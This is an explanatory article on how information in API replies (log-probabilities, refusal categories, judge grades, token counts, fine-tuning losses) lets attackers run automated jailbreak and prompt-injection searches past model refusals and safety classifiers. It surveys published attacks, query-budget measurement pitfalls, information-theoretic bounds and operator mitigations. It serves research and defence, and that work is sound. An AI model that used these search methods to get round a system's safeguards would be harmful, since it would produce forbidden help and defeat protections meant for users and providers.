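# How scores, refusals and log-probabilities help attackers steer language models

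## How attackers use a model's replies to choose the next attempt

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or malware. Many also add safety classifiers, separate models that block prompts or answers they classify as harmful. A jailbreak is a prompt that obtains the forbidden help despite these safeguards. The target is the model or service under attack, including any classifiers.

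Companies sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send prompts and collect replies automatically. An attacker can send one variant of a request after another this way and choose each new variant based on the last reply. How quickly this search succeeds depends on how much information the replies reveal. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured the effect on seven models, counting one prompt and its reply as one query. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer text, about a hundred with the model's numerical scores for each token, and a few dozen with its full reasoning.

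### What one query returns

An API returns more than the text a chat user sees. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* API reference page lists separate fields for the answer and for a refusal, a code for why the model stopped, and counts of the tokens used, including reasoning tokens. One stop code means that OpenAI's content filters removed text. Developers can also request moderation results and log-probabilities, though support varies by model.

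Anthropic's refusals include more detail. When a safety classifier declines a request to one of the newer Claude models, the developer receives an ordinary reply with the stop code "refusal". According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the reply also gives the policy area, such as cyber or biological harm, and a one-sentence explanation. Both fields are empty if the refusal fits no named area. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, failures such as exceeding a rate limit return an HTTP error code instead of a stop code. A program can therefore immediately distinguish a prompt blocked by a classifier from a busy server.

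A refusal can also cut off an answer after the customer has received part of it. Anthropic tells developers to discard the fragment, but an attacker can keep it. Some models also write a reasoning trace, the intermediate thinking that comes before the answer. Anthropic lets developers read a summary of this trace and has a separate refusal category for prompts meant to make the model copy its reasoning into the answer.

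### Log-probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw. A log-probability is the logarithm of one of these probabilities. Engineers prefer logarithms because the probability of a whole sentence is a product of many small numbers, which logarithms turn into a sum. OpenAI's interface can return the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position.

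Log-probabilities can show an attacker which of two refused requests came closer to succeeding. Suppose a model refuses two versions of a harmful request in exactly the same words, but the probability of opening with a compliant word such as "Certainly" is 0.001 for the first version and 0.01 for the second. The log-probability rises from about −6.9 to −4.6, so the attacker knows to build on the second version.

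An attacker who can see log-probabilities can compare the two versions with two queries. Without them, the attacker would have to send each version many times and count the compliant openings. In 100 tries, the first version would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one, and the second about a 63% chance, so 200 queries would still leave some doubt about which version works better.

The example makes log-probabilities look somewhat more useful than they are. A compliant first word does not guarantee a harmful answer, and the API omits any word outside the 20 most likely. The log-probabilities also come from the model, not from the classifier in front of it, so if a classifier blocks the prompt before the model writes anything, the API has none to report.

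### The search loop

Most automated attacks share a four-step structure, described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them by sending them to the target model and examining what it returns, selects the promising ones, and updates the method for producing the next batch. The candidates can come from random edits, a second language model or a person.

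In each round of one of their attacks, a language model read a sample of earlier attempts and the target's responses, then wrote eight new candidates. Another model, called a judge, graded each response from 1 to 10. The attacker usually runs the judge. The team used this attack for prompt injection, a relative of jailbreaking in which the attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, but the loop is the same for both.

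Nasr and colleagues chose grades over the simplest possible score, a yes or no to whether the attack succeeded, because a yes or no gives the search no measure of progress and in effect makes it random. Every failure gets the same score, so the attacker can't tell which attempts came closer. Repeated attempts can still succeed by luck. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an attempt with a 1% chance of success, repeated independently 90 times, has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. A signal that guides the search improves on this by raising each attempt's chance of success as the search goes on.

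How useful a signal is depends on the attack. Nasr and colleagues found that log-probabilities didn't help their search against agents, so they relied on the target's text and the grades. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, token scores didn't help attackers who reworded their prompts without using the replies or the scores.

### The ladder of access

Attacks differ most in what the attacker must be able to see. The table is ordered from the most access to the least. The last row refers to a surrogate, which is a model that the attacker controls and uses as a stand-in for the target.

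| What the attacker sees | What a search can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Calculate which changes to the prompt should make the wanted answer more likely |
| Log-probabilities, or a classifier's confidence score | Rank two failed attempts by number |
| The text of the reply | Read refusals and partial answers, and have a judge grade them |
| One bit, blocked or allowed | Record which variants get through |
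| Nothing | Prepare a prompt in advance, often on a surrogate, and send it blind |

A search that uses gradients can still take many queries. Gradients describe the effect of very small changes, but a prompt can only change by whole tokens. Nasr and colleagues call gradient methods still unreliable for this reason, and cite a well-known one that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a suffix of 20 tokens. An attacker who has the weights can at least run all of these queries on private hardware, where no provider sees them.

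When attackers get very little feedback, they struggle to tell whether a change to the prompt helped, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026). The paper's attack still got guidance from single bits of feedback, but it needed a very large number of queries. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes the extreme case, a "no-box" attacker who receives no feedback from the target during the attack, not even a refusal.

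These levels of access are usually called white-box, gray-box and black-box, but authors use the terms inconsistently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one who can query it but knows little about it. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know a model's architecture but not its parameters. NIST wrote these definitions for predictive systems such as image classifiers, and its black-box attacker may receive confidence scores as well as predicted labels.

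Jailbreak researchers use the terms "black-box" and "gray-box" inconsistently. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) classes attacks that use log-probabilities as gray-box, while *TASO* (2025) calls the same access black-box. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access into two kinds, with and without scores. An attack reported as "black-box" may therefore depend on a response field that a given service does not return, and readers can tell only from the paper's description of its threat model.

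### What an operator can switch off

"Leakage" is the common word for all of this, but it covers problems that need different remedies. Some information is explicit in the target's output, such as log-probabilities, the policy area of a refusal, or a reasoning trace, and an operator can remove it by deleting a field. The attacker may still be able to recover part of that information by sending more queries, as in the example above, where two hundred queries achieved roughly the same result as two.

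Attackers can also produce their own feedback wherever a service returns text, by using a judge to grade how far each reply goes towards the harmful answer. Because the grade isn't part of the reply, the operator could only prevent this by withholding the text, which honest customers need. The operator can, however, leave the judge very little to work with by returning a fixed one-line refusal instead of one that explains its reasons and then answers the harmless half of the question.

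Attackers can also draw inferences from details such as response times, error codes and token counts. Kaneko and Baldwin mention latency as one such clue. The Claude API, for example, can pass a declined request to a second model. Anthropic documents that when the first model declines before writing anything, the customer's wait for the first byte includes the declined attempt. Attackers learn nothing new from that delay today, since the reply names the model that answered. If Anthropic removed the name, they might still be able to infer the handover from the delay.

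Token counts can also reveal information to an attacker. If the first model declines partway through a non-streamed answer, the final reply omits the unfinished text, but the usage record still counts its tokens and so indicates how far the model got. Preventing such leaks requires changes that make the service worse for every user, such as delaying fast replies until they take as long as slow ones.

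### Success rates and query budgets

Researchers report two basic numbers for an attack. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a reply counted as harmful or, if the target is a classifier, gets past it. Researchers count success per request, so a request on which the attack fails 99 times and succeeds once counts as a full success. The query budget is the number of queries an attack needs or is allowed. Outside the laboratory, queries also cost money, and Anthropic bills for refusals in some categories even when the model has written nothing, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

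An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts it was allowed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes an earlier study in which a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an established one 31%. The study scored the new attack on the best of 392 responses to each request, but the established one on a single response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses 98% of the time, so the comparison cannot show that the new method is better.

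Repeating the same request is generally a strong competitor to a search guided by the model's replies. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, 100 times each to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, and a fairly strict judge found at least one harmful answer for half of them. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% on the same model with 50 repetitions and a very high randomness setting, close to the 88% that another study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. Their figure overstates how well repetition works on harmful requests, because the 160 test prompts, borrowed from that study, include innocent questions such as how to use a dating app. Still, anyone who claims that a signal speeds up the search ought to show that the search beats blind repetition at the same number of queries.

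The choice of judge can matter more than the budget. Nguyen and colleagues used two judges to score attacks that translate the request into a less common language. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases rated 96.0% of the attacks successful, while a language model that also checked how specific and convincing the answer was rated 2.7% successful. The researchers read a sample of 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

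A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make one look easier to attack than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where half of the attacks succeed on each system and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rate is 46% on one system and 60% on the other, because on the second the judge recognises more of the real successes but also counts more of the failures as successes. When a judge's scores guide the search, the search can also end up exploiting the judge's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues saw an attack raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed little about the defence, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

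Query counts can also be misleading. Nasr and colleagues report that their search attack took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, but these medians exclude every case in which the attack had found nothing after 800 queries. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, for example, the median of 58 queries leaves out the quarter of cases in which the attack never succeeded. The team also warns that its success rates are not necessarily comparable across defences, because it followed each defence's own test procedure.

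The useful comparisons for judging a signal's value are those within one experiment, where the target, requests, judge and attack stay fixed and only the contents of the reply change. Kaneko and Baldwin's drop from a thousand queries to a hundred comes from such a comparison. Their judge counted any reply that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful as a success, whether or not it answered the request, so a stricter judge might well raise all of their query counts. The ratio between the counts is probably more reliable than the counts themselves.

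## Theory: how leaked information limits the number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin measured query counts to test a formula in which the number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to the information each reply leaks. If the formula is right, an operator can calculate how much showing log-probabilities or reasoning would reduce that number before deciding whether to show them. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from their university, MBZUAI, presents the formula as a way to set a safety budget. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, selected Kaneko and Baldwin's paper as a Spotlight.

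The measurements show that disclosure has a large effect. But the proof of the formula contains an error, and the formula measures the wrong thing for jailbreaks. A different argument, based on counting the possible replies, does give a limit on the search for a jailbreak, but that limit is very low.

### Mutual information and the claimed bound

Kaneko and Baldwin treat each query as a message sent over a noisy channel. T is what the attacker wants to learn, such as whether an attack succeeds or the wording of a hidden system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Z is everything the attacker sees in the reply. The mutual information I(Z;T) is the average number of bits by which seeing Z reduces uncertainty about T.

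One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If T is equally likely to be yes or no and the reply always reveals it, I is 1 bit. If the reply is wrong 10% of the time, I falls to 0.53 bits, and if the reply has nothing to do with T, I is zero.

The paper's first theorem concerns an attacker who accepts a probability ε of being wrong. The attacker must send at least N queries, where

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

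and I is the most that any one query can leak. For ε = 0.001, log₂(1/ε) is about 10, so the attacker needs ten queries at one bit each or a hundred at a tenth of a bit. Halving the leak doubles the cost.

The second theorem is meant to show that an attacker can come close to this minimum. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each reply, the attacker calculates how many times more likely that reply is if T is yes than if T is no, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. The attacker answers "yes" when the total passes an upper threshold and "no" when it passes a lower one. The more clearly a reply points to one answer, the more it moves the total.

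If 10% of replies are wrong, each reply moves the total up or down by about 3.2 bits. The thresholds for ε = 0.001 are about 10 bits from zero, so the attacker stops once one answer leads the other by four replies, which takes five queries on average.

### The error in the proof

The first theorem fails in a simple case. Suppose T is a fair coin toss and the reply gives the result without error. The attacker then learns T with certainty from one query, but the theorem requires ten queries at ε = 0.001, and the required number grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

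The proof begins correctly, with Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the chance of error to the information received. Xu and Raginsky (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds on Bayes Risk in Decentralized Estimation*, a paper that Kaneko and Baldwin cite, give the version for an even yes-or-no question. In the present notation it is

N × I ≥ 1 − h(ε)

where h(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability ε. For ε = 0.001, h(ε) is about 0.011. The attacker must therefore collect 0.989 bits, which one noiseless reply supplies.

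Kaneko and Baldwin then observe, again correctly, that the uncertainty left at the end is less than log₂(1/ε). They conclude that N × I must be at least log₂(1/ε), but this does not follow, because it treats an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty as a lower bound on the information the attacker must gather. Used correctly in Fano's inequality, the upper bound gives only N × I > 1 − 10, which is true of any attack. The answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit, so no attacker could gather ten bits about it.

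The logarithm belongs in the formula when replies are noisy. Xu and Raginsky consider a single bit sent repeatedly over a channel that flips a fixed share of the messages. The chance of error falls exponentially with the number of repetitions, so the repetitions needed grow with log(1/ε). But dividing by I gives the wrong minimum. When 10% of replies are wrong, the claimed minimum for ε = 0.001 is 19 queries, yet a majority vote over nine replies is wrong only 0.09% of the time.

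Wald's test needs even fewer queries, five on average. This is below the supposed minimum because the proof contains a second error. It treats the average step of the running total as roughly equal to the mutual information, but the average step is always at least twice as large. In the 10% example, the average step is 2.5 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

The paper also describes an abrupt change in the number of queries needed, which is supposed to grow like 1/ε when the target leaks nothing but grows like log(1/ε) when it leaks a little. However, blind repetition already gives logarithmic growth without any leak. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 688 attempts to reduce the chance of total failure to one in a thousand, and 1,375 to reduce it to one in a million.

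### Hidden text

The theory holds up much better for attacks that try to recover a secret. If the secret is equally likely to be any of K strings, Fano's inequality gives

N ≥ ((1 − ε) × log₂K − 1) / I

Kaneko and Baldwin also derive this version, and it is sound. A random 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so an attacker who receives one bit per reply needs at least 127 queries at ε = 0.001. An attacker can come close to this minimum. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, describe one who recovers an n-bit secret with about n yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the remaining possibilities.

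Kaneko and Baldwin derive the sound version of the bound, then simplify it back to log₂(1/ε)/I on the ground that K is large. The simplified bound is true here, but it omits the size of the secret, which mostly determines how many queries an attacker needs. For the 128-bit key, it gives 10 queries instead of 127.

Real secrets are easier to guess than random keys, because many system prompts open with similar phrases and an attacker may need only most of the text. Kaneko and Baldwin, for example, counted an extraction as successful when its overlap with the hidden text reached 0.80 on a standard measure. Xu and Raginsky's general result accounts for both predictable wording and partial matches by replacing 1/K with the probability that the best single guess, made before any query, would be close enough to the secret.

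MBZUAI's idea of a budget makes sense for secrets, because an operator who allows N queries and leaks at most I bits per query reveals at most N × I bits, and can compare that total with the size of the secret.

### Counting the prompts a search can reach

In a jailbreak, by contrast, T is whether a reply counts as harmful, which the attacker can find out by reading the reply. The attacker still needs to find a prompt that works. Kaneko and Baldwin define the number of queries needed in terms of the chance that the attack has still failed after N queries, but their theorem concerns the chance that the attacker guesses T wrongly. These chances differ because an attacker can judge every reply correctly and still receive only refusals.

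*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) provides a statistical argument for a limit on the search itself. It considers analysts who repeatedly test ideas on the same data, choosing each test in light of earlier results. If k bits are enough to record all the earlier results, there are at most 2^k possible records, so a misleading outcome is at most 2^k times as likely as it would be for a test chosen in advance.

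The same reasoning applies to an attacker. Suppose that no single prompt, chosen before the attack, has more than a probability p of working on the target. The attacker follows a fixed plan that lays down what to send after every possible series of replies. (A plan with random choices is a mixture of fixed plans, so it can't beat the best of them.)

If each reply is one bit, the plan has one possible first prompt, two possible second prompts, four possible third prompts and so on. Over N queries it contains at most 2^N − 1 prompts in all. The chance that the attacker reaches one that works is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is less than p × 2^N. For replies that carry up to b bits,

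chance of success ≤ p × 2^(bN)

If p is one in a million and b is 1, a plan of 18 queries contains 262,143 prompts and so has at most a 26% chance of success. Even odds first become possible at 19 queries, when the plan contains 524,287 prompts. Without feedback, the attacker has only a list of prompts, which must contain at least 500,000 for the same odds.

Nineteen queries is the minimum, and a real attack may need more. To reach nineteen, the attacker would need every query to halve the remaining possibilities, and would have to know in advance which prompts do that.

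*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses the opposite extreme, where a reply to one input carries no information about any other. It considers evaluators looking for rare inputs that trigger hidden unsafe behaviour, which is mathematically the same task, and scatters those inputs at random. It proves that m queries then find a trigger with a probability of at most m times the triggers' share of all inputs, however cleverly the evaluator uses earlier replies. If one input in a million is a trigger, an even chance of finding one takes at least 500,000 queries, the same as without feedback.

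Real safeguards lie between the extremes. A classifier that has learned from examples tends to treat similar prompts alike, so a near miss gives the attacker information about similar prompts. Davies and colleagues could not have guided their attack by single bits if the classifier's mistakes had no pattern. Theorems about bits can't determine how much pattern a given target has, so it has to be measured by experiment.

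The counting bound is also weak when replies are long. If a reply can carry 20 bits, little more than one token of text, the minimum number of queries for a one-in-a-million prompt drops to two. The bound is therefore useful mainly for services that return very little information per reply.

### When a single bit is informative

A one-bit reply carries a full bit of information only when both answers are equally likely. In general, the information it carries is measured by its entropy, the average uncertainty that the answer removes. Each reply has an entropy of 1 bit if the target blocks half of the attacker's prompts, but only about 0.011 bits if it blocks 99.9% of them, because the attacker can then predict nearly every reply.

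If the attacker sees at most one "allowed" before finding the prompt that works, the choice of the next prompt can depend only on whether and when that "allowed" came. A plan of N queries then contains N(N + 1)/2 prompts instead of 2^N − 1, and the lower bound for the one-in-a-million case rises from 19 queries to 1,000.

| "Allowed" replies before the one that succeeds | Fewest queries for even odds |
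|---|---|
| None | 500,000 |
| At most one | 1,000 |
| At most two | 145 |
| Any number | 19 |

The top row describes a target that allows a prompt only when the attack has succeeded. Until then, the attacker sees only blocks and has to guess blindly, which is the problem that led Nasr and colleagues to use grades. The allowed-or-blocked bit speeds up the search only if the target also allows some failed attempts or some harmless test prompts. An attacker who can find prompts near the edge of what the target permits gets a more even mix of answers, and so learns more from each query.

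Xu and Raginsky's inequality gives a similar result from the average information. By this inequality, an attacker needs about 9 bits in total for even odds of finding a one-in-a-million prompt, or nearly 800 queries at 0.011 bits per reply.

At one bit per reply, the inequality gives a minimum of 9 queries, lower than the 19 from counting, because mutual information is an average. For example, an attacker might have a 50% chance of learning the working prompt, which is about 20 bits, and otherwise learn nothing. That attacker receives 10 bits on average and succeeds half of the time. Dwork and colleagues warn that in data analysis, too, a low average leak does not guarantee that bad outcomes stay rare. An operator who relies on the average number of bits leaked could miss a few replies that reveal a lot.

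### Why a score helps more than a yes or no

Searches usually advance by small improvements, and small improvements are hard to see in yes-or-no results. Suppose that one prompt succeeds 50% of the time and a variant succeeds 51% of the time. The number of trials of each prompt at which a gap of this size reaches the usual 95% level of statistical significance is

n = 2 × 1.96² × σ² / d²

Here d is the difference, 0.01, and σ² is the variance of a single result. A yes-or-no result at even odds has a variance of 0.25, so the attacker needs about 19,200 trials of each prompt.

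Now suppose that each reply yields a score between 0 and 1, that the variant raises the average score by the same 0.01, and that the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance is 0.0025, a hundredth of the earlier figure, so 192 trials of each prompt are enough. At either sample size, the attacker would detect a real improvement only about half of the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many trials in both cases, so scores still reduce the number needed by a factor of about 100.

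Entropy sets an upper limit on what a reply can reveal, but the attacker may learn far less. The yes-or-no replies in this example have the maximum entropy of 1 bit, but almost all of that entropy comes from chance. Each reply gives only about 0.00007 bits of information about whether the prompt's success rate is 50% or 51%.

The size of the advantage depends on the noise in the score, and 0.05 is only an illustration. A log-probability can have almost no noise, since the same model given the same prompt returns nearly the same number each time, so a single reading may be enough. A judge's grade varies more. Either is useful only if it rises as the attack gets closer to succeeding, and a precise score of the wrong thing would quickly send the search in the wrong direction.

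### Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment

The experiment covered seven models released between mid-2024 and spring 2025: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. Besides jailbreaks, Kaneko and Baldwin tested the extraction of system prompts and "relearning" attacks, which try to make a model reproduce articles that researchers have trained it to forget. In each case the attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with token scores, the answer with reasoning, or all three. They capped each attack at 2,000 queries.

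Two of the attack methods used the target's replies, and a third, included for comparison, kept rewording the request without using them. In PAIR, a second language model reads the target's refusal and rewrites the request, and the researchers also gave it the token scores or the reasoning. The other method that used the replies is based on the GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) attack and improves a string of tokens at the end of the prompt one position at a time.

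For each model, the researchers estimated the leakage I, plotted it against the number of queries N on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line. If N is inversely proportional to I, the line has a slope of −1. The average slopes ran from −0.97 to −1.03 for the attacks that used the replies, and from −0.32 to +0.26 for rewording, which ignores the replies.

Kaneko and Baldwin attribute the drop in query counts to roughly half a bit of extra leakage per query. They put the starting point for jailbreaks at "thousands" of queries in their conclusion but "about a thousand" in their abstract. The lower figure is more believable because queries were capped at 2,000.

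The slopes support an inverse relation between leakage and the number of queries, but they do not show that the theorem holds, because they are no evidence that the constant is log₂(1/ε). Any formula that divides a constant by I produces a slope of −1, including the valid bound for hidden strings, in which the constant depends on the size of the secret.

The leakage figures are hard to interpret for jailbreaks. The researchers counted a jailbreak as successful if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the response, so the text of the response already determines T. In principle, token scores and reasoning can add no further information about T, and I should be the same whenever the attacker sees the same responses.

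The researchers, however, estimated I indirectly, by training a small network on top of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They used it to estimate I in three ways and kept the highest estimate. Their estimate may rise partly because the extra material made success easier for this network to recognise. MBZUAI acknowledges in its article that the estimates are approximate.

The results for reasoning have another weakness. DeepSeek-R1 writes a reasoning trace by default, but GPT-4o mini and the OLMo 2 models wrote one only because the researchers told them to think step by step. That instruction changes what the model writes as well as what the attacker sees. A fair test of disclosure would have the model reason in both conditions and hide the trace from the attacker in one.

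The choice of judge could add to the problem. A model that discusses a dangerous topic at length before answering produces more text that the moderation tool might flag. If the researchers gave the tool both the reasoning and the answer, showing the reasoning would have raised the measured success rate even if the attacker ignored it.

The results for token scores depend on how the researchers adapted GCG. Their version, described in the paper's appendix, does not use the original method's gradients. At each position, it tries every candidate token and keeps the one that most raises the probability of accepting words relative to refusing words. When the target's token scores are unavailable, the attack estimates these probabilities by sampling replies repeatedly.

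Much of the gap between a thousand queries and a hundred could come from the extra sampling in that last step. Hiding scores does force an attacker to sample more, but how much more depends on how many samples the researchers drew for each candidate, and a more efficient attack might narrow the gap. The researchers must also have tested only a small number of candidates, because these models have vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens or more, and trying every token at a single position would have exceeded the cap of 2,000 queries many times over.

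These caveats do not cast doubt on the conclusion that disclosure reduces the number of queries an attacker needs. The attacks that used the extra signals needed fewer queries on all seven models, and the number of bits a score can reveal gives a good reason to expect this. However, the tenfold and thirtyfold reductions were measured with these particular attacks on models that are now more than a year old, so they may not hold for other attacks or newer models.

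### Randomness and the later use of the formula

Kaneko and Baldwin also varied how randomly the models chose their words. They lowered the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 1.0 to 0.3. Separately, they lowered a second setting, which limits the choice to the most probable words, from 0.95 to 0.5. Less random output leaked fewer bits by their estimate, and attacks needed more queries. The slope stayed near −1, so the number of queries was roughly inversely proportional to the leakage, although the paper calls the increase exponential.

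Fixing the temperature at a low value doesn't protect against every attack. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes one that extracts personal data from an AI agent's memory. The attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 stayed stable across temperatures. It needs very few queries and doesn't depend on a long search, so low randomness has less to slow down. Together, the two results suggest that temperature affects some iterative searches but that a low setting is not a general defence.

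Cui and colleagues also used the formula log₂(1/ε)/I unchanged. They plotted the logarithm of their attack's failure rate against the number of queries and took the steepness of the line as the number of bits leaked per query. They obtained more than 1 bit per query for GPT-5.4.

Plain repetition produces the same kind of line. Their attack succeeded on 69% of the test cases at the first attempt. If each new attempt independently had the same 69% chance of success, the failure rate would shrink by a factor of 3.3 each time. Their method would then estimate a leak of 1.7 bits per query, even though the attacker learned nothing between attempts.

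## Experiments with log-probabilities

An attacker can use log-probabilities as a score, to check whether a new version of a prompt has made the model more likely to open with a word such as "Sure". Log-probabilities can also be a source of text, because they reveal alternative words that the model did not output. When a model refuses, those words can include parts of the harmful answer. Both uses rely on the same API field, but an operator needs different restrictions to stop them.

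### Searching for a prompt

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) put each harmful request into a hand-written template, added a string of arbitrary tokens, and changed a few of those tokens at random, up to 10,000 times. They kept a change only if it raised the log-probability of a chosen first word in the model's reply, such as "Sure". GPT-4 judged the attack successful on every test request against many models of the time, including Mistral 7B, Nemotron-4 340B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat.

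The log-probabilities mattered much more on some models than on others. Mistral 7B answered every request with the template alone, so the search had nothing to add. Llama 2 Chat refused every request with the template alone, and the search raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. The log-probabilities may not account for all of that increase, because the search also added a string of odd tokens and thousands of extra queries. Nguyen and colleagues showed, by repeating unaltered requests, that extra queries alone can be very effective on this model.

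Hiding log-probabilities blocks only one of several ways to attack a model. Claude models returned none, but Andriushchenko and colleagues jailbroke them by either reusing prompts that had worked on another model or writing the first words of Claude's reply and letting the model continue. Attackers can also use a judge's grade in place of log-probabilities, as Koo et al. (2026) did in *Align to Misalign* when they reached a 100% success rate on Claude 4 Sonnet.

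In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) try to make a target model produce an exact harmful sentence chosen in advance, which is harder than an ordinary jailbreak. They use a surrogate model to shortlist promising changes to the prompt, then use the target's log-probabilities to choose which ones to keep.

One comparison, with Vicuna 13B as the surrogate and Vicuna 7B as the target, comes close to isolating the value of access to the target. Prompts prepared entirely on the surrogate got the target to produce none of the 574 sentences. When the search could also read the target's scores, it obtained 38.8% of them. However, the first attacker received no feedback at all, so the result does not show how scores compare with the ordinary text of a reply.

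Against GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the attack got the model to produce 79.6% of the sentences for at most ten cents each, and 86.0% for at most twenty cents. The budget allowed roughly 650 scored candidates per sentence. Much of this success depended on a good starting prompt, which produced 28% of the sentences before any search. When the researchers started from random tokens, they succeeded on only two of the first 20 sentences. With so few queries, the scores helped little unless the search began close to a working prompt.

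The same experiments confirm that a log-probability can be a very precise score. When Hayase and colleagues sent one prompt to GPT-3.5 a thousand times, the log-probability of the target sentence had a standard deviation of 0.068. The best and worst candidates the search kept at any time usually differed by at least 3, more than 40 times that standard deviation, so one reading per candidate was enough.

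Precise scores can make up for not having the model's weights. The researchers built a version of the attack that tried random token changes, without gradients or a surrogate model. On Vicuna 7B it outperformed the original, gradient-based GCG attack by about 30%. They had also improved how the search chose which token to change, and with gradients this improved version was about twice as efficient as the original. Gradients helped, but much less than the difference in access might suggest.

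A classifier's confidence score can guide a search in the same way. OpenAI's moderation service returned a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. Hayase and colleagues searched for a string of tokens that lowered the sum of the scores. After 2,000 requests, they had a 20-token string that kept 99.2% of 554 new harmful sentences from being flagged. About a third of the sentences in the full set passed without any added string, so the string accounts for only part of that result. The search didn't require the thresholds for the flags, because the scores fell gradually long before a flag changed.

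### What a capped list hides

An attacker looking for a prompt that makes the model open with a compliant word, such as "Sure", needs to know that word's probability. In early 2024, OpenAI's chat API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely words. According to *PAL* (2024), compliant words were often missing from that list, which left the attacker without a score.

At the time, attackers could recover the missing number because OpenAI let customers add a bonus to any token's score to steer a model towards certain words. A large enough bonus pushed the wanted word into the top five, and the attacker could then calculate its probability without the bonus. In March 2024, OpenAI stopped the bonus from affecting the returned list. Two months later, Hayase and colleagues noted that attackers could still infer the probabilities, but at a much higher cost.

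When a list of log-probabilities is capped at the top 20 tokens, a token missing from it has a probability of at most 1/21, or about 4.8%, because at least 20 others are as likely or likelier. For a list of five, the limit is 1/6, or about 16.7%. A token below the limit may still appear. If a model is almost certain to begin its refusal with "I", for example, the other 19 places in a top-20 list go to very unlikely tokens, and "Certainly" might be one of them with a probability of 0.0001.

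If an API returns log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, an attacker can't see progress below that cutoff. When "Sure" rises from the 400th most likely token to the 21st, the attacker sees no change until it rises again. The cap helps most when the first prompt is far from working. If the attacker starts with a good template, "Sure" may already be in the top 20, and the cap then hides nothing the search needs.

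An API that returns only the probability of the token the model chose still gives attackers a score, though a weaker one than a longer list would. If the probability of "I" at the start of a refusal falls from 0.999 to 0.95, the attacker knows that other openings have become more likely, but not which ones. An operator who wants to remove this score completely must withhold the probabilities.

### Fine-tuning losses as a substitute

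An operator can remove log-probabilities from its ordinary API but still return a similar number through its fine-tuning service. Several companies let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further, on their own examples. Each example pairs a prompt with the desired answer, and the service reports a loss, which measures how unlikely the model found that answer.

In the standard calculation, the loss is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the loss is 4.6. The customer chooses the answer, so the top-20 limit doesn't apply and the customer can get the loss for any sentence, however unlikely.

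Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, used the reported training loss to attack Google's Gemini models with prompt injection rather than a jailbreak. They requested training steps so small that the model hardly changed, which meant the loss still described the original model.

The loss was an imperfect substitute for the log-probabilities because it seemed to include an unknown amount that depended on the prompt, which is a problem for a search that compares prompts. For long answers, this amount made little difference, and the loss matched the log-probabilities almost perfectly. For short answers, the team tested sets of ten variants of a prompt. The variant with the lowest loss was usually among the best few by log-probability, but not always the best.

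The researchers ran the attack on 40 examples from PurpleLlama, Meta's security benchmark. As an unusually good control, they repeated it with random numbers in place of the losses, keeping the length of the added text, the number of rounds and the method of proposing changes the same.

| Target | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with real losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
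| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The real losses added about 21 percentage points on both models. The rest of the improvement, 19 points on one model and 16 on the other, came from random changes. Comparing only the first and last columns would make the effect of the real losses look almost twice as large as it was.

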